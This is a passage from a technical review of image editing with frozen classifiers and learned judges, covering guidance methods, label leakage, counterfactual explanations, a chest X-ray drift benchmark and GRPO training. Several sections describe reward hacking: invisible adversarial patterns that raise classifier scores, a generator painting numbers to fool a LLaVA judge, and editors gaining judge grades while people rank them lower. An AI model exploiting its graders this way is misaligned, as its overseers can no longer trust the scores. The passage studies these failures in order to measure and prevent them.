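A weight ω of 1 gives the ordinary conditional prediction, and a larger weight exaggerates the condition's effect. Using weight ω corresponds to sampling from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^ω, which favours pictures that clearly match the condition.

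*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exaggerates attributes that nobody asked to change. Suppose the source shows a young woman and the user requests a smile. The condition then reads "smiling, female, young", and the exponent ω applies to all of it. Suppose two possible edits have equally good smiles, but she looks her age in the first and like a teenager in the second. The model gives "young" a probability of 60 per cent in the first and 99 per cent in the second. The age term then favours the second edit by a factor of 1.65 when ω is 1, and by a factor of 4.5 when ω is 3.

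The test used 1,000 small photographs of faces. The editor inverted each photograph to a noisy latent, changed one attribute in the condition and denoised the latent. Separate classifiers then scored the results for smile, sex and age. The table shows the change in each classifier's AUC, in percentage points, when the guidance rose from 1 to 3. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a face that should have the attribute above one that should not, so a rise means the attribute became more pronounced across the set.

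| Requested change | Guidance | Smile | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | one weight, 3.0 | +12.3 | +3.0 | +11.7 |
| Smile | factored, 3.0 and 1.2 | +13.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Sex | one weight, 3.0 | +11.6 | +7.4 | +10.4 |
| Sex | factored, 3.0 and 1.2 | +0.8 | +7.9 | −3.9 |
| Age | one weight, 3.0 | +11.0 | +4.2 | +15.4 |
| Age | factored, 3.0 and 1.2 | −0.8 | −5.7 | +25.3 |

With a single weight, requests for a smile made the faces' ages more pronounced by almost as much as the smiles. When the request concerned sex, smile and age both rose by more than sex did, partly because sex started at 91.8 and had little room to rise. In their comparison with other methods, Xia and colleagues report the smile edits' side effect on sex, 3.0 points, but omit the much larger effect on age.

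Their remedy is to split the condition into the attributes that should change and those that should not, and to give each group its own weight:

ε = ε(∅) + ω₁ · (ε(c₁) − ε(∅)) + ω₂ · (ε(c₂) − ε(∅))

Here c₁ contains only the requested attributes and c₂ contains only the others, with the remaining entries of each set to zero. In the table, ω₁ is 3.0 and ω₂ is 1.2. The method requires no retraining, but each step takes three passes through the denoiser instead of the two that ordinary guidance takes.

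The factored version removed most of the unwanted exaggeration but introduced some changes in the opposite direction. After age edits, the AUC for sex fell by 5.7 points, so it had become harder to tell whether a face was male or female. Xia and colleagues count lower values as better for attributes that should stay the same, but the ideal change is zero, so a fall is also drift.

In medical images, editing one feature can also change others. On chest X-rays, changing the patient's sex with a single weight of 3 raised the AUC for sex by 7.5 points and the AUC for the other attributes by an average of 10.7. With factoring, the increases were 7.6 and 0.6 points. In one mammogram, a request to change breast density also increased the number of visible round skin markers, which are stickers unrelated to density.

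Guidance isn't the only cause. The X-ray comparison includes HVAE, an earlier generator fine-tuned against attribute predictors. HVAE raised the AUC for sex by 7.4 points and for the other attributes by 9.0. Its fine-tuning is closer than guidance to training an editor on a classifier's score, but HVAE is a different kind of model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

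Xia and colleagues measured a handful of attributes, but others can drift too. Some of their smiling faces gained glasses or looked like someone else. The method also requires someone to sort a list of attributes into two groups beforehand. A prompt such as "A clear photo of a frog" names a single class, so there is nothing to split. Increasing the guidance on that prompt would favour the most recognisable frogs, which are unlikely to look like the half-hidden one in the source image.

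### Leaking the label by leaving things out

An editor can also misuse the label without drawing anything false. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) found this problem in methods that explain a classifier's decisions. These methods score each part of the input, such as a word or a pixel, by its importance to the decision, and a user looks at the highest-scoring parts. Many popular methods require a class to explain, and researchers often give them the true one.

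Jethani and colleagues prove that the selected parts can then predict the true class better than the whole input does. Their example has two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The label is 1 with probability (x₁ + 0.5)/2, and the method may show only one feature. Suppose x₁ is 0.2, which makes the probability of label 1 equal to 0.35. If the label is 1, the method hides x₁ and shows the constant, and a reader who sees only that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5. If the label is 0, the method shows x₁, and the reader correctly gives label 0 a probability of 0.65. The true label therefore always looks at least as likely as it would with both features in view, and sometimes more likely. The average logarithm of the probability the reader gives it rises from −0.65 to −0.55.

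The editor misleads the reader by using the label to choose what to hide, although everything it leaves visible is genuine. For example, a full hospital discharge note might imply a 55 per cent chance that the patient will return. Hiding "denies" in "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80 per cent.

A method that doesn't receive the label can't beat the whole input on average. The proof uses the data processing inequality, which also limits editors that don't receive the label. The same is true of a method that uses the classifier's predicted class, although it can still make that prediction look too certain in individual cases.

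Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods on heart recordings, photographs of retinas and hospital notes. When given the true label, many of them selected parts of the input that gave better predictions than the whole input. An imperfect judging model could produce the same pattern if it worked better with fewer features. But the researchers' own methods, which don't use the label, scored only slightly above the whole-input level, so most of the other methods' improvement probably came from the label.

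An editor told that an animal is a frog could smooth away the warts that suggest a toad and leave every other pixel alone. The result would contain no invented frog and would differ little from the source by LPIPS, but the classifier's added confidence would come from the label the editor was given. Such an edit would be harder to detect than the blatant replacements in the ORACLE runs.

### A definition of leakage for editors

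Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a formal definition. A selector ζ looks at an input x and returns a mask h, which marks the features to keep. Write x_in for the values of the features it keeps. The selector has no label leakage if, for every possible selection,

p(y | x_in) = p(y | x_in, h, ζ)

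The left side is the probability of the label given only the visible values. The right side is the probability given those values and the fact that this selector selected them. If the two differ, the selection carries information about the label.

In their example, the label is the sum of two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The selector hides both features when both are 0. Someone who treats the blank as uninformative would give a sum of 0 a probability of 25 per cent, but someone who knows how the selector works can be certain the sum is 0. The other combinations are masked in a similar way, so the label can always be read even though 62.5 per cent of the feature values are hidden. The selector doesn't need to be given the label, because it can compute the sum from the features and encode it in the mask.

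The definition also applies to editors if the edited picture, x′, replaces the visible features. A viewer who thinks x′ is an ordinary photograph should then assign the same probability to each class as a viewer who knows which editor made it. An editor that overstates its evidence fails this condition even if it never sees the label. Suppose sources of a certain kind are 60 per cent likely to show a frog, and the editor turns all of them into the same crisp frog. The first viewer is 99 per cent sure of a frog, but the second is only 60 per cent sure.

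Yet an ORACLE editor, whose prompt contains the true label, nearly passes. It draws a crisp frog that makes the first viewer 99 per cent sure of the label, and the second viewer, who knows what the prompt contained, is even surer. Unlike a selector, which can only hide features, an editor can add features that show both viewers the label.

Another result from Oosterhuis and colleagues fills this gap. They prove that a selector is free of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the visible values, and not on the label or the hidden values. The part about the label translates to editors as

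p(x′ | x, y) = p(x′ | x)

For a given source image, the label must not affect which edits are likely. An ORACLE editor, which is told the label, fails this requirement because it turns the same murky photograph into a frog under one prompt and a mantis under another. Deliberately supplying a wrong label can reveal this dependence on the label. The part about hidden values should not be carried over, because restoration requires the edited picture to preserve information about its source.

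### When the class is the request

It is still right to name the class when the user wants a new class, because p(x′ | x, y) should then depend on y. Jethani and colleagues make a similar allowance for explanations. A chemist who wants to know which parts of molecules help stop a bacterium growing should use a method that focuses on that one outcome for every molecule. The outcome is then part of the question and reveals nothing about an individual molecule.

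Supplying the label can be reasonable in restoration too. A photographer who saw the frog knows what it is and may want a clearer picture for people to look at. Telling the editor "frog" rules out restorations that show a toad. But the photographer can't then cite the classifier's correct answer as evidence that the restoration worked.

When a user requests an edit, the errors are any other changes the editor makes. Total distance from the source measures these errors poorly because it also includes the requested change. An editor that ignored the request and returned the source would score zero. Chang, Yao and colleagues report an average LPIPS of 0.13 for adding a mustache and 0.43 for turning cats into dogs. The second figure is higher mostly because turning a cat into a dog requires a larger change than adding a mustache.

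Xia and colleagues reduce this problem by reversing the edit. They add the smile, remove it and compare the result with the original photograph. A perfect editor would bring back the same face. LPIPS between the original and the recovered face was 0.082 with a guidance weight of 1, rose to 0.155 with a single weight of 3, and was 0.122 with factored guidance. The test can miss unwanted changes, because an editor could hide a faint copy of the source in its output and recover the face from that. It also doesn't show which unrequested details changed, so someone has to list what should stay the same, such as the leaf, the light and the frog's posture, and check each item.

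## Experiments that edit one image at a time by following a classifier's gradient

A classifier's gradient is the direction of change in a picture that would raise the score fastest. Experiments that follow it on a single photograph don't change any weights, so they show fairly directly what kinds of change raise the score. They all edit toward a named class or quality, so they test requested changes rather than restoration.

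### Changing the pixels directly

The simplest version, gradient ascent, works on the pixels themselves. Each update is

x ← x + λ ∇ₓL(x, y)

where L(x, y) is the logit for the wanted class and λ is the step size. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Suppose that moving any one of them by one brightness level, in the favourable direction, raises the logit by 0.00002. Moving all of them raises it by about 16, and nobody can see a change of one level in 255. The classifier learned from photographs, which don't differ from one another by such patterns, so nothing in its training taught it to ignore them. Drawing a frog would also raise the frog logit, but it requires large, coordinated changes, and gradient ascent takes whatever gives the fastest rise at the current picture.

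Chang and colleagues used gradient ascent on 300 generated pictures as a baseline for the trajectory method described earlier. The reward was ImageReward, a network that predicts how much people will like a picture made for a given prompt. After 100 updates, the average ImageReward score had risen from 0.15 to 1.91, the highest of any method they tested. The score on HPSv2, a separate network that also predicts people's preferences, fell from 0.2385 to 0.2247. This drop was about as large as the best gain any method achieved on HPSv2. Scores from a third network, which predicts aesthetic quality, also fell.

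Gradient ascent left the pictures mostly unchanged apart from severe artefacts, and their average LPIPS distance from the source, 0.147, was the lowest of all the methods. It would have seemed the best editor if judged only on reward and this distance. But 42 people who rated edited pictures out of 5 for quality gave it 2.5 and the trajectory method 3.4.

Another test is closer to the case of a frozen CLIP classifier. It edited pictures of faces to match descriptions such as "A smiling man", with CLIP's similarity between picture and description as the reward. Gradient ascent doubled the similarity from 0.18 to 0.36. With CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, that would add 18 to a class's logit. Yet ImageReward, used as a separate check on whether the picture matched the request, hardly changed (from −0.240 to −0.233). The trajectory method reached a slightly lower CLIP similarity of 0.34 but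 raised ImageReward to 0.10.

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give an example of this failure in *FASTER*. Their method trains a small network for each picture to make the edit. When the edit was meant to add sunglasses to a face, using CLIP's score as the reward raised that score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. They then added a term that compares the image generator's predictions given a description of the source picture with those given a description of the wanted one. This version drew visible sunglasses but scored only 0.271, well below the picture without them.

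### Guidance inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can restrain such changes because it has learned what photographs look like. The denoiser normally picks the next picture from a bell curve with centre μ and variance Σ. Classifier guidance moves the centre to

μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

where xₜ is the current noisy picture, p(y | xₜ) is the classifier's probability for the wanted class, and s sets the strength.

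With an ordinary frozen classifier, most methods replace xₜ with an estimate of the finished picture, (xₜ − σₜε)/αₜ, where ε is now the noise that the denoiser predicts and αₜ and σₜ are the weights on picture and noise from the editing loop. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this helps. When ConvNeXt, an accurate ImageNet classifier, guided the edits, it assigned 95 per cent of the resulting pictures to the wanted class with the estimate and 37 per cent without it. The estimate made no difference for two classifiers trained on noisy images.

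The estimate is blurry because it averages all the clean pictures that could have produced the same noisy one. The reward's gradient at this average can differ greatly from its gradient at any of those pictures. Suppose a spot on a frog's back is equally likely to have a brightness b of 0.2 or 0.8, and the reward is (b − 0.5)², which favours contrast with a grey leaf. The slope is 0.6 if the spot is 0.8, so the edit should brighten it, and −0.6 if the spot is 0.2, so the edit should darken it. At the average of 0.5 the slope is zero, so guidance gives no direction, even though the source photograph shows which kind of spot it is.

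When the reward is complicated, its gradient at the blurred estimate usually gives some direction, but following it may add edges or textures that fit the blurred estimate and clash with the final image. Chang and colleagues warn of this structural damage. Starting from an inverted source doesn't prevent it, because these methods have no way to correct the path once guidance pushes it elsewhere.

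### Adjusting the whole path

The trajectory method takes the gradient at a finished picture instead. It runs as follows:

1. Inversion computes a path from the source image back to a partly noisy latent. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the path covers 25 of the usual 50 steps.
2. The program calculates the reward's gradient at the clean end of the path. In the first round, this is the source image itself.
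3. It carries the gradient back along the path, through the denoiser, to find the push at each step that would raise the final reward fastest.
4. It moves the adjustment at each step part of the way towards that push.
5. It runs the path forward again from the same noisy latent with the new adjustments, which gives a new finished picture.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 about 20 times. The update in step 4 is

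uₜ ← uₜ − λ(uₜ + pₜ)

where uₜ is the adjustment and −pₜ the push. It stops changing when uₜ equals −pₜ. Under the method's penalty of ½‖u‖², a little more adjustment costs u itself, and at the stopping point this equals the extra reward it would bring. A single weight on the reward controls the strength of the whole edit.

Chang and colleagues prove that a common form of guidance, called DPS, computes its push as if the rest of the path were a single jump from the noisy picture to the estimate. Their own method follows every step. It must also repeat the calculation, because each push is correct only for the path it was computed on. When they replaced the repeated rounds with one large update, the pictures had obvious artefacts.

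The table compares the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DPS, FreeDoM and TFG are guidance methods that start from an inverted source image. The reward was ImageReward in the preference test and the logit of a new class in the class test. In the class test, CLIPScore measures the similarity between the image and a description naming that class.

| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | LPIPS (preference) | Class logit | CLIPScore | LPIPS (class) |
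|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.15 | 0.2385 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.91 | 0.2247 | 0.147 | 24.9 | 0.191 | 0.225 |
| DPS | 1.60 | 0.2323 | 0.288 | 20.4 | 0.181 | 0.325 |
| FreeDoM | 1.60 | 0.2226 | 0.550 | 17.9 | 0.174 | 0.480 |
| TFG | 1.71 | 0.2362 | 0.293 | 18.9 | 0.176 | 0.297 |
| Trajectory method | 1.89 | 0.2526 | 0.172 | 23.4 | 0.194 | 0.225 |

In the preference test, only the trajectory method raised HPSv2. All three guidance methods lowered it and moved the pictures much further from their sources. The settings may explain part of that distance, because the guidance methods worked back through 70 per cent of the denoising steps and the trajectory method through only half. But on Stable Diffusion 3, where all the methods used 70 per cent, the trajectory method had a higher reward and a lower LPIPS than the guidance methods. The trajectory method is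 slower, taking about 61 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 15 to 37 seconds for the guidance methods.

### The test with a robust classifier

In the class test, which used 300 ImageNet photographs, gradient ascent did almost as well as the trajectory method. It reached a higher logit at the same LPIPS, and its CLIPScore was only slightly lower. (Chang and colleagues give two figures, 0.85 and 0.82, for how similar CLIP found the same gradient-ascent edits to their sources. The trajectory method's 0.83 lies between them.)

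As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, this happens because the classifier was adversarially robust. Its training included images deliberately altered, within a small limit, to make it misclassify them. To classify such images correctly, it has to rely on features too large for those alterations to erase. Raising its logit then requires a visible change, so even plain gradient ascent has to start drawing something.

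The class test is therefore weak evidence of how the trajectory method would behave with an ordinary classifier, the kind most people with a frozen classifier have. The ImageReward and CLIP tests better support the claim that the method avoids reward hacking, because gradient ascent visibly failed in those tests and the trajectory method did not.

The trajectory method's lead over guidance in the class test is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 3 with their own implementations. The three guidance methods reached logits of 20.6 to 21.6 and the trajectory method reached 18.9, with nearly the same CLIPScores. The main comparison doesn't report how far the edited images were from the source, so the guidance methods may have scored higher by changing more of the picture. Zhou and colleagues' own method reached 29.9 and had the highest CLIPScore. In one example,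 it turned a lorikeet into an African grey parrot while keeping the bird's outline and head position.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength of the reward in the ImageReward task. At the highest setting, the ImageReward score was barely higher than at moderate settings, while HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score all got worse during optimisation. The curves average only three images, but they fit the pattern in the gradient-ascent results.

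### Counterfactual explanations and borrowed gradients

Researchers who use counterfactual images to explain classifiers have worked on this problem for longer, because people can't learn what a decision depended on from a pattern they can't see.

DiME and DVCE, two early diffusion methods from 2022, both start denoising from a half-noised copy of the source and guide the denoising with the classifier's gradient at the estimated clean picture. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), who introduced DVCE in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found that it didn't work with ordinary classifiers. When they guided it with a Swin transformer, an accurate ImageNet model, DVCE barely changed a picture of a ladybug, yet the model became 99 per cent confident that the picture showed a weevil. The diffusion model didn't prevent this adversarial change. A picture with a faint pattern on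 it still looks realistic, so the denoiser doesn't necessarily remove all of the pattern.

They fixed this by borrowing the gradient of a second, robust classifier. Let v be the gradient of the classifier to be explained and w that of the robust one, both scaled to length 1. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, the program follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction closest to w that is still within 30 degrees of v:

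u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w⊥

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, scaled to length 1. This is called cone projection, because the allowed directions form a cone around v. A small enough step along u always raises the original classifier's score, and the second term adds changes that a person can see.

DVCE also has a term that pulls the picture towards its source. Each update follows

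0.1 · (class direction) − 0.15 · (direction of increasing distance from the source)

with both directions scaled to length 1, so that the balance stays the same for every picture and classifier. This term deals with a problem that robustness leaves open. Augustin and colleagues adapted an earlier method, Blended Diffusion, to the same robust classifier. It sometimes reached high confidence with pictures that had nothing in common with the original, for example when it turned a dingo into a wolf. A robust classifier makes invisible patterns ineffective, but it is just as satisfied with content substitution as any other classifier. Blended Diffusion had a distance term too, but no setting of it worked for all pictures. Its average LPIPS was 0.58, compared with 0.35 for DVCE.

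Twenty people judged the results. They found meaningful changes towards the new class in 62 per cent of DVCE's pictures and 39 per cent of Blended Diffusion's, but rated only 35 per cent of DVCE's pictures realistic, compared with 52 per cent of Blended Diffusion's. Augustin and colleagues point out that a picture could count as realistic without showing the new class.

### How much the robust classifier contributes

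Väth and colleagues tested DVCE on a larger scale. For the main comparison, they edited 50 photographs from each of six ImageNet classes towards a similar class, such as cheetah to leopard. They then ran both the guiding classifier and several others on the edited images. The table gives the percentage of edits classified as the new class.

| Guiding classifier | Guiding classifier, with projection | Others, with projection | Guiding classifier, without projection | Others, without projection |
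|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 84 | 65–76 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 98 | 3–10 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |
| Swin | 90 | 30–64 | 71 | 1–28 |
| Untrained network | 0 | 14–23 | 0 | 0–4 |

Without projection, ConvNeXt assigned the new class to 83 per cent of the edits it had guided, but no other classifier did so for more than 20 per cent. Most of these edits were therefore adversarial. Projection helped a great deal, but even the robust classifier that supplied the borrowed gradient assigned the new class to only 28 per cent of ConvNeXt's edits.

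The untrained network had random weights, so its gradient carried no information about leopards. With projection, the other classifiers still assigned the edits to the target class 14 to 23 per cent of the time, and without it almost never. The leopard's spots in those pictures must have come from the robust classifier. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reached the same conclusion by comparing gradients. In 100 DVCE edits, the two classifiers' gradients were more than 60 degrees apart in 98 per cent of comparisons, so the program used the projection nearly all the time. An explanation produced this way therefore partly describes the robust classifier instead of the one it is meant to explain.

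Taking the gradient from a robust classifier is less of a drawback for someone who only wants to change a picture, as long as that classifier recognises the class reliably. But robust classifiers tend to be less accurate. The robust ResNet-50 in this test classified 58 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 88 per cent for ConvNeXt.

LPIPS was not very informative here either. Without projection, the average distance from the source was about 0.25 for edits guided by ConvNeXt and 0.22 for those guided by the untrained network. Presumably most of this distance came from noising and denoising the picture, and the adversarial change that changed ConvNeXt's output added only about 0.03.

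The need for a robust classifier may depend on the direction of the edit. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) describes edits to photographs of the retina. An ordinary classifier's gradient added barely noticeable lesions when the target was disease, and robust or projected gradients gave more realistic ones. The diffusion model could still remove lesions with the ordinary classifier when the target was health. Perhaps a clear retina is close to what the denoiser would produce anyway, so weak guidance is enough.

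More recent methods also limit where the picture may change. *MaskDiME* (2026) adds an adaptive mask to the diffusion process, and *CLEAR* (2026) aims to preserve the regions outside the edit. A mask can protect the leaf around a frog, but an editor can still add an invisible pattern to the frog or replace it with a different one.

### CIB-Med-1: adding fluid to chest X-rays

These studies mainly concern adversarial changes. In *Beyond Target Scores*, Zhou (2026) instead measured off-target changes in chest X-rays edited to show more pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. Effusion often occurs with other findings, such as an enlarged heart, so an editor might raise the effusion score by enlarging the heart.

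Zhou's benchmark, CIB-Med-1, uses a frozen classifier that gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for every finding on a list. The effusion score should rise, and 14 others should stay still:

- in the lungs: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), consolidation, pneumonia, edema, lung opacity, fibrosis and emphysema
- around the heart: an enlarged heart and an enlarged central chest region
- around the lungs: pneumothorax, pleural thickening and other pleural findings
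- elsewhere: fractures and support devices such as tubes

Zhou started from 240 real X-rays and had each editor take 20 steps towards more effusion, five times per X-ray with different random noise. All the editors used Stable Diffusion 2.1 with further training on chest X-rays. For each finding k, the drift is

Dₖ = (1/T) Σₜ |vₖ(xᵗ) − vₖ(x⁰)|

where vₖ is the classifier's score for the finding, x⁰ the original X-ray, xᵗ the picture after step t, and T the number of steps. Suppose the edema score starts at 0.30 and is 0.35, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.50 after four steps. The differences are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20, and the drift is their average, 0.15. Averaging over the steps means that a finding which appears halfway and then disappears still counts. The benchmark reports the median of the 14 drifts and their 90th percentile, which reflects the worst-affected findings.

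Progress on the target has two measures. The trend is the rank correlation between step number and effusion score, and it equals 1 if the score rises at every step. The inversion rate is the share of steps at which the score falls.

The unconstrained editor follows the gradient of the effusion logit alone. The constrained one follows

∇ℓ_eff − λ Σₖ wₖ · sgn(vₖ(x) − vₖ(x⁰)) · ∇ℓₖ

where ℓ_eff and ℓₖ are the logits for effusion and for finding k, and sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. If the edema score has risen above its starting value, the edema term pushes it down, and if it has fallen below, the term pushes it up. The weight wₖ is larger for findings already present in the X-ray and for those that vary a lot between patients with similar amounts of effusion. Zhou says that this form tolerates small random fluctuations better than a squared penalty would. The formula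 suggests the opposite, since it pushes back as hard against a deviation of 0.001 as against one of 0.5.

| Editor | Trend | Inversion rate | Median drift | 90th percentile | Agreement with trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained guidance | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Text prompt | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 1.30 | – |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Constrained guidance | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

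The constrained editor kept nearly the same trend as the unconstrained one, with less than half the median drift and a third of the drift at the 90th percentile. Drift was greatest in the findings most closely associated with effusion in the original X-rays, such as edema, lung opacity and atelectasis. When Zhou removed the edema term from the constraint, the median drift rose by 0.17. Since a median of 14 values barely moves when only one changes, several other findings must have drifted along with edema.

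Some of the drift figures can't be right as defined. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so no drift can exceed 1, but the table lists 1.30 and 1.55. Even 0.98 would require some findings to go from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present at the first step and stay there. Zhou doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the figures are on some other scale, such as logits, the comparison between editors may still hold, but the sizes mean little.

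The trend also measures only the order of the scores. An editor that raised the effusion score from 0.30 to 0.32 in 20 steps would have a perfect trend and very little drift. Zhou reports that progress levels off as the constraint gets stronger, but doesn't report how far each editor raised the score. Part of the lower drift may therefore come from adding less fluid.

### The radiology trainees

Two radiology trainees were given 30 series of edited X-rays from each of three editors, without knowing which editor had made them, and ordered the X-rays within each series by severity. Zhou compared their order with the intended one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.61 means about 80 per cent of pairs of X-rays were in the intended order, and 0.47 means about 74 per cent.

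The 95 per cent intervals were 0.45 to 0.74 for the constrained editor, 0.28 to 0.63 for the unconstrained one and 0.08 to 0.48 for InstructPix2Pix. The first two overlap considerably, so the study is only weak evidence that the constraint made the progression clearer. It is better evidence that the effusion became visibly worse in the constrained series, because an adversarial change would have given the trainees no visible difference to sort the images by.

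### Whether correlated changes are errors

Some of this drift may be medically accurate. Fluid around a lung (effusion) can press on it and partly collapse it (atelectasis), so a realistic X-ray with much more effusion may well show more atelectasis. An editor that prevents this could produce X-rays unlike those of any real patient.

Zhou replies by distinguishing simulation from control. Simulation tries to reproduce how findings occur together in patients. Control means changing one finding without changing the others, and the benchmark tests only this. The reply is convincing for the uses Zhou has in mind. Someone who wants to know whether a diagnostic program responds to fluid or to heart size needs X-rays that differ only in fluid, even if such patients are rare. Some of the correlation between findings also comes from how hospitals decide whom to X-ray and what to record, rather than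 from physiology. But for a teacher who wants to show students how a patient might deteriorate, the unconstrained editor's atelectasis could be correct, and it would be odd to call it reward hacking.

The reply doesn't address possible overlap between the labels. Fluid appears white on an X-ray, and a classifier may count a white area at the base of the lung as lung opacity. If it does, even a perfect edit that adds only fluid would show drift in the lung opacity score. Comparing X-rays of the same patient before and after an effusion grew would show roughly how much drift to expect from real fluid, but Zhou measured associations only between different patients.

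A small artificial model in the same work avoids this problem because its true factors are known. Its effusion score is z₁ + ρz₂, where z₁ is the real effusion, z₂ is an unrelated infection, and ρ is the strength of the false link between them. The score's gradient is (1, ρ), so an editor that follows it adds half a unit of infection for every unit of effusion when ρ is 0.5, and none when ρ is zero. Zhou found this pattern, and the constraint suppressed the infection. In a test on real X-rays, Zhou painted a white patch high in the lung, where fluid would not collect, so strengthening the patch could not pass for a real effect of effusion. The unconstrained editor often strengthened it anyway to raise the effusion score.

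### One classifier that guides and grades

The same classifier steers the constrained editor and measures its drift. The editor pushes 14 scores back to their starting values, and those same scores then move less in the benchmark. This shows that the constraint works as an optimisation, but the X-ray may have changed more than the scores did. Zhou doesn't name the classifier or describe it as robust. With an ordinary classifier, a faint pattern could hold the edema score still while visible edema spread through the lung, just as a faint pattern made the Swin model classify the ladybug as a weevil. Measuring drift with a second classifier that wasn't used for guidance would help to rule this out.

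Zhou admits that the classifier is an imperfect stand-in for clinical truth and that it misses any damage outside its list of findings. For example, InstructPix2Pix distorted ribs, which the classifier can't flag unless it misclassifies them as fractures. The trainees are the only check that doesn't depend on the classifier, and they judged only the order of severity. Asking them to mark edema, heart size and the other findings on the first and last X-ray of each series would have tested the drift directly.

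## Experiments that train editors on the scores of learned judges

Most recent editors follow written instructions, such as "remove the child" or "put this bottle on a bathroom shelf". No fixed list of classes covers every instruction, so researchers train these editors on scores from a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Like the classifiers, this judge is frozen. It receives the instruction and the edited image, usually with the source image, and returns a score, for example from 1 to 5.

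A judge can be used as a classifier whose classes are grades, because it assigns a probability to each possible grade before it writes one. Edit-R1, an existing recipe for training editors, takes its reward from these probabilities. For example, if the judge gives 60 per cent to a grade of 4 and 40 per cent to a grade of 5, the average grade is 4.4.

The important difference is that a judge, unlike a classifier, can be given the source image. It could then lower the grade for any unrequested change, but whether it does depends on its prompt's instructions and what the model can detect.

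### Group-relative training

The judge often runs on a separate machine and returns only numbers, so most of this work uses reinforcement learning. The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers first developed for language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on applying it to images, video, sound and other media. The editor makes a group of G edits of the same photograph under the same instruction, and each edit's reward rᵢ becomes an advantage:

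Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

As in DDPO, training then favours edits that score above the average. Many recent editors turn noise into a picture by a fixed path, so every edit from the same starting noise would be identical. The training procedure therefore adds randomness along the way.

Dividing by the standard deviation within each group means that a tiny difference in reward can steer the training as strongly as a large one. Suppose four edits get rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.84. Their advantages are −0.58 for the first three and 1.73 for the last. Rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 give exactly the same advantages. If the judge gives every edit in a group the same grade, any other term in the reward determines the update.

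### Painted numbers

In an early example of an exploited judge, Black and colleagues in 2023 trained a text-to-image generator with DDPO on feedback from LLaVA, a frozen vision-language model. LLaVA wrote a short description of each picture, and the reward was BERTScore, which measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to paint text resembling the number instead of drawing that many animals, and LLaVA's descriptions still earned the reward.

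Anyone looking at such a picture would notice the lettering, so this is not an adversarial change in the sense used here. It worked because the reward depended on a written description, and a vision-language model can get a number by reading painted text as well as by counting animals.

A later case involved a judge that graded only how well pictures followed their prompts. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when short prompts only named objects, their generator tended to produce black shadows of those objects, which still matched the words. They fixed this by making the reward depend on image quality too.

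### Higher grades, more drift

Unlike those two generators, the editors tested in *CoCoEdit* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had a source image to preserve. The experiments started with Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor, and about 40,000 photographs, each with an instruction and a mask marking the region to edit. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored how well each edit worked and how good the picture looked.

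Training one open editor on the judge's grades alone raised its score on GEdit-Bench, an editing benchmark, from 7.56 to 7.74 out of 10. Outside the masked region, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between source and edit fell from 19.5 to 18.2 decibels, which corresponds to about a third more squared error. The grade rose steadily during training while the pixel similarity kept falling. FLUX.1 Kontext, another open editor, lost much more similarity to the source under Edit-R1. Its score rose from 6.29 to 7.11, but its signal-to-noise ratio fell from 24.2 to 19.0 decibels, or about three times the squared error.

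A drop in pixel similarity doesn't prove that people would mind, but Wu and colleagues also asked 30 volunteers, mostly computer vision researchers, to rank edits of 100 pictures. On GEdit-Bench, the original Qwen editor had an average rank of 2.7, where 1 is best, and the version trained with Edit-R1 averaged 3.3, although the benchmark's judge scored the trained version higher. The same happened with FLUX.1 Kontext. The volunteers were told to look for unnecessary changes and could see the mask, so they were probably stricter than ordinary users. Even so, this is good evidence of reward hacking, because training raised the judge's scores but made people rank the edits lower.

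### Why judges miss small changes

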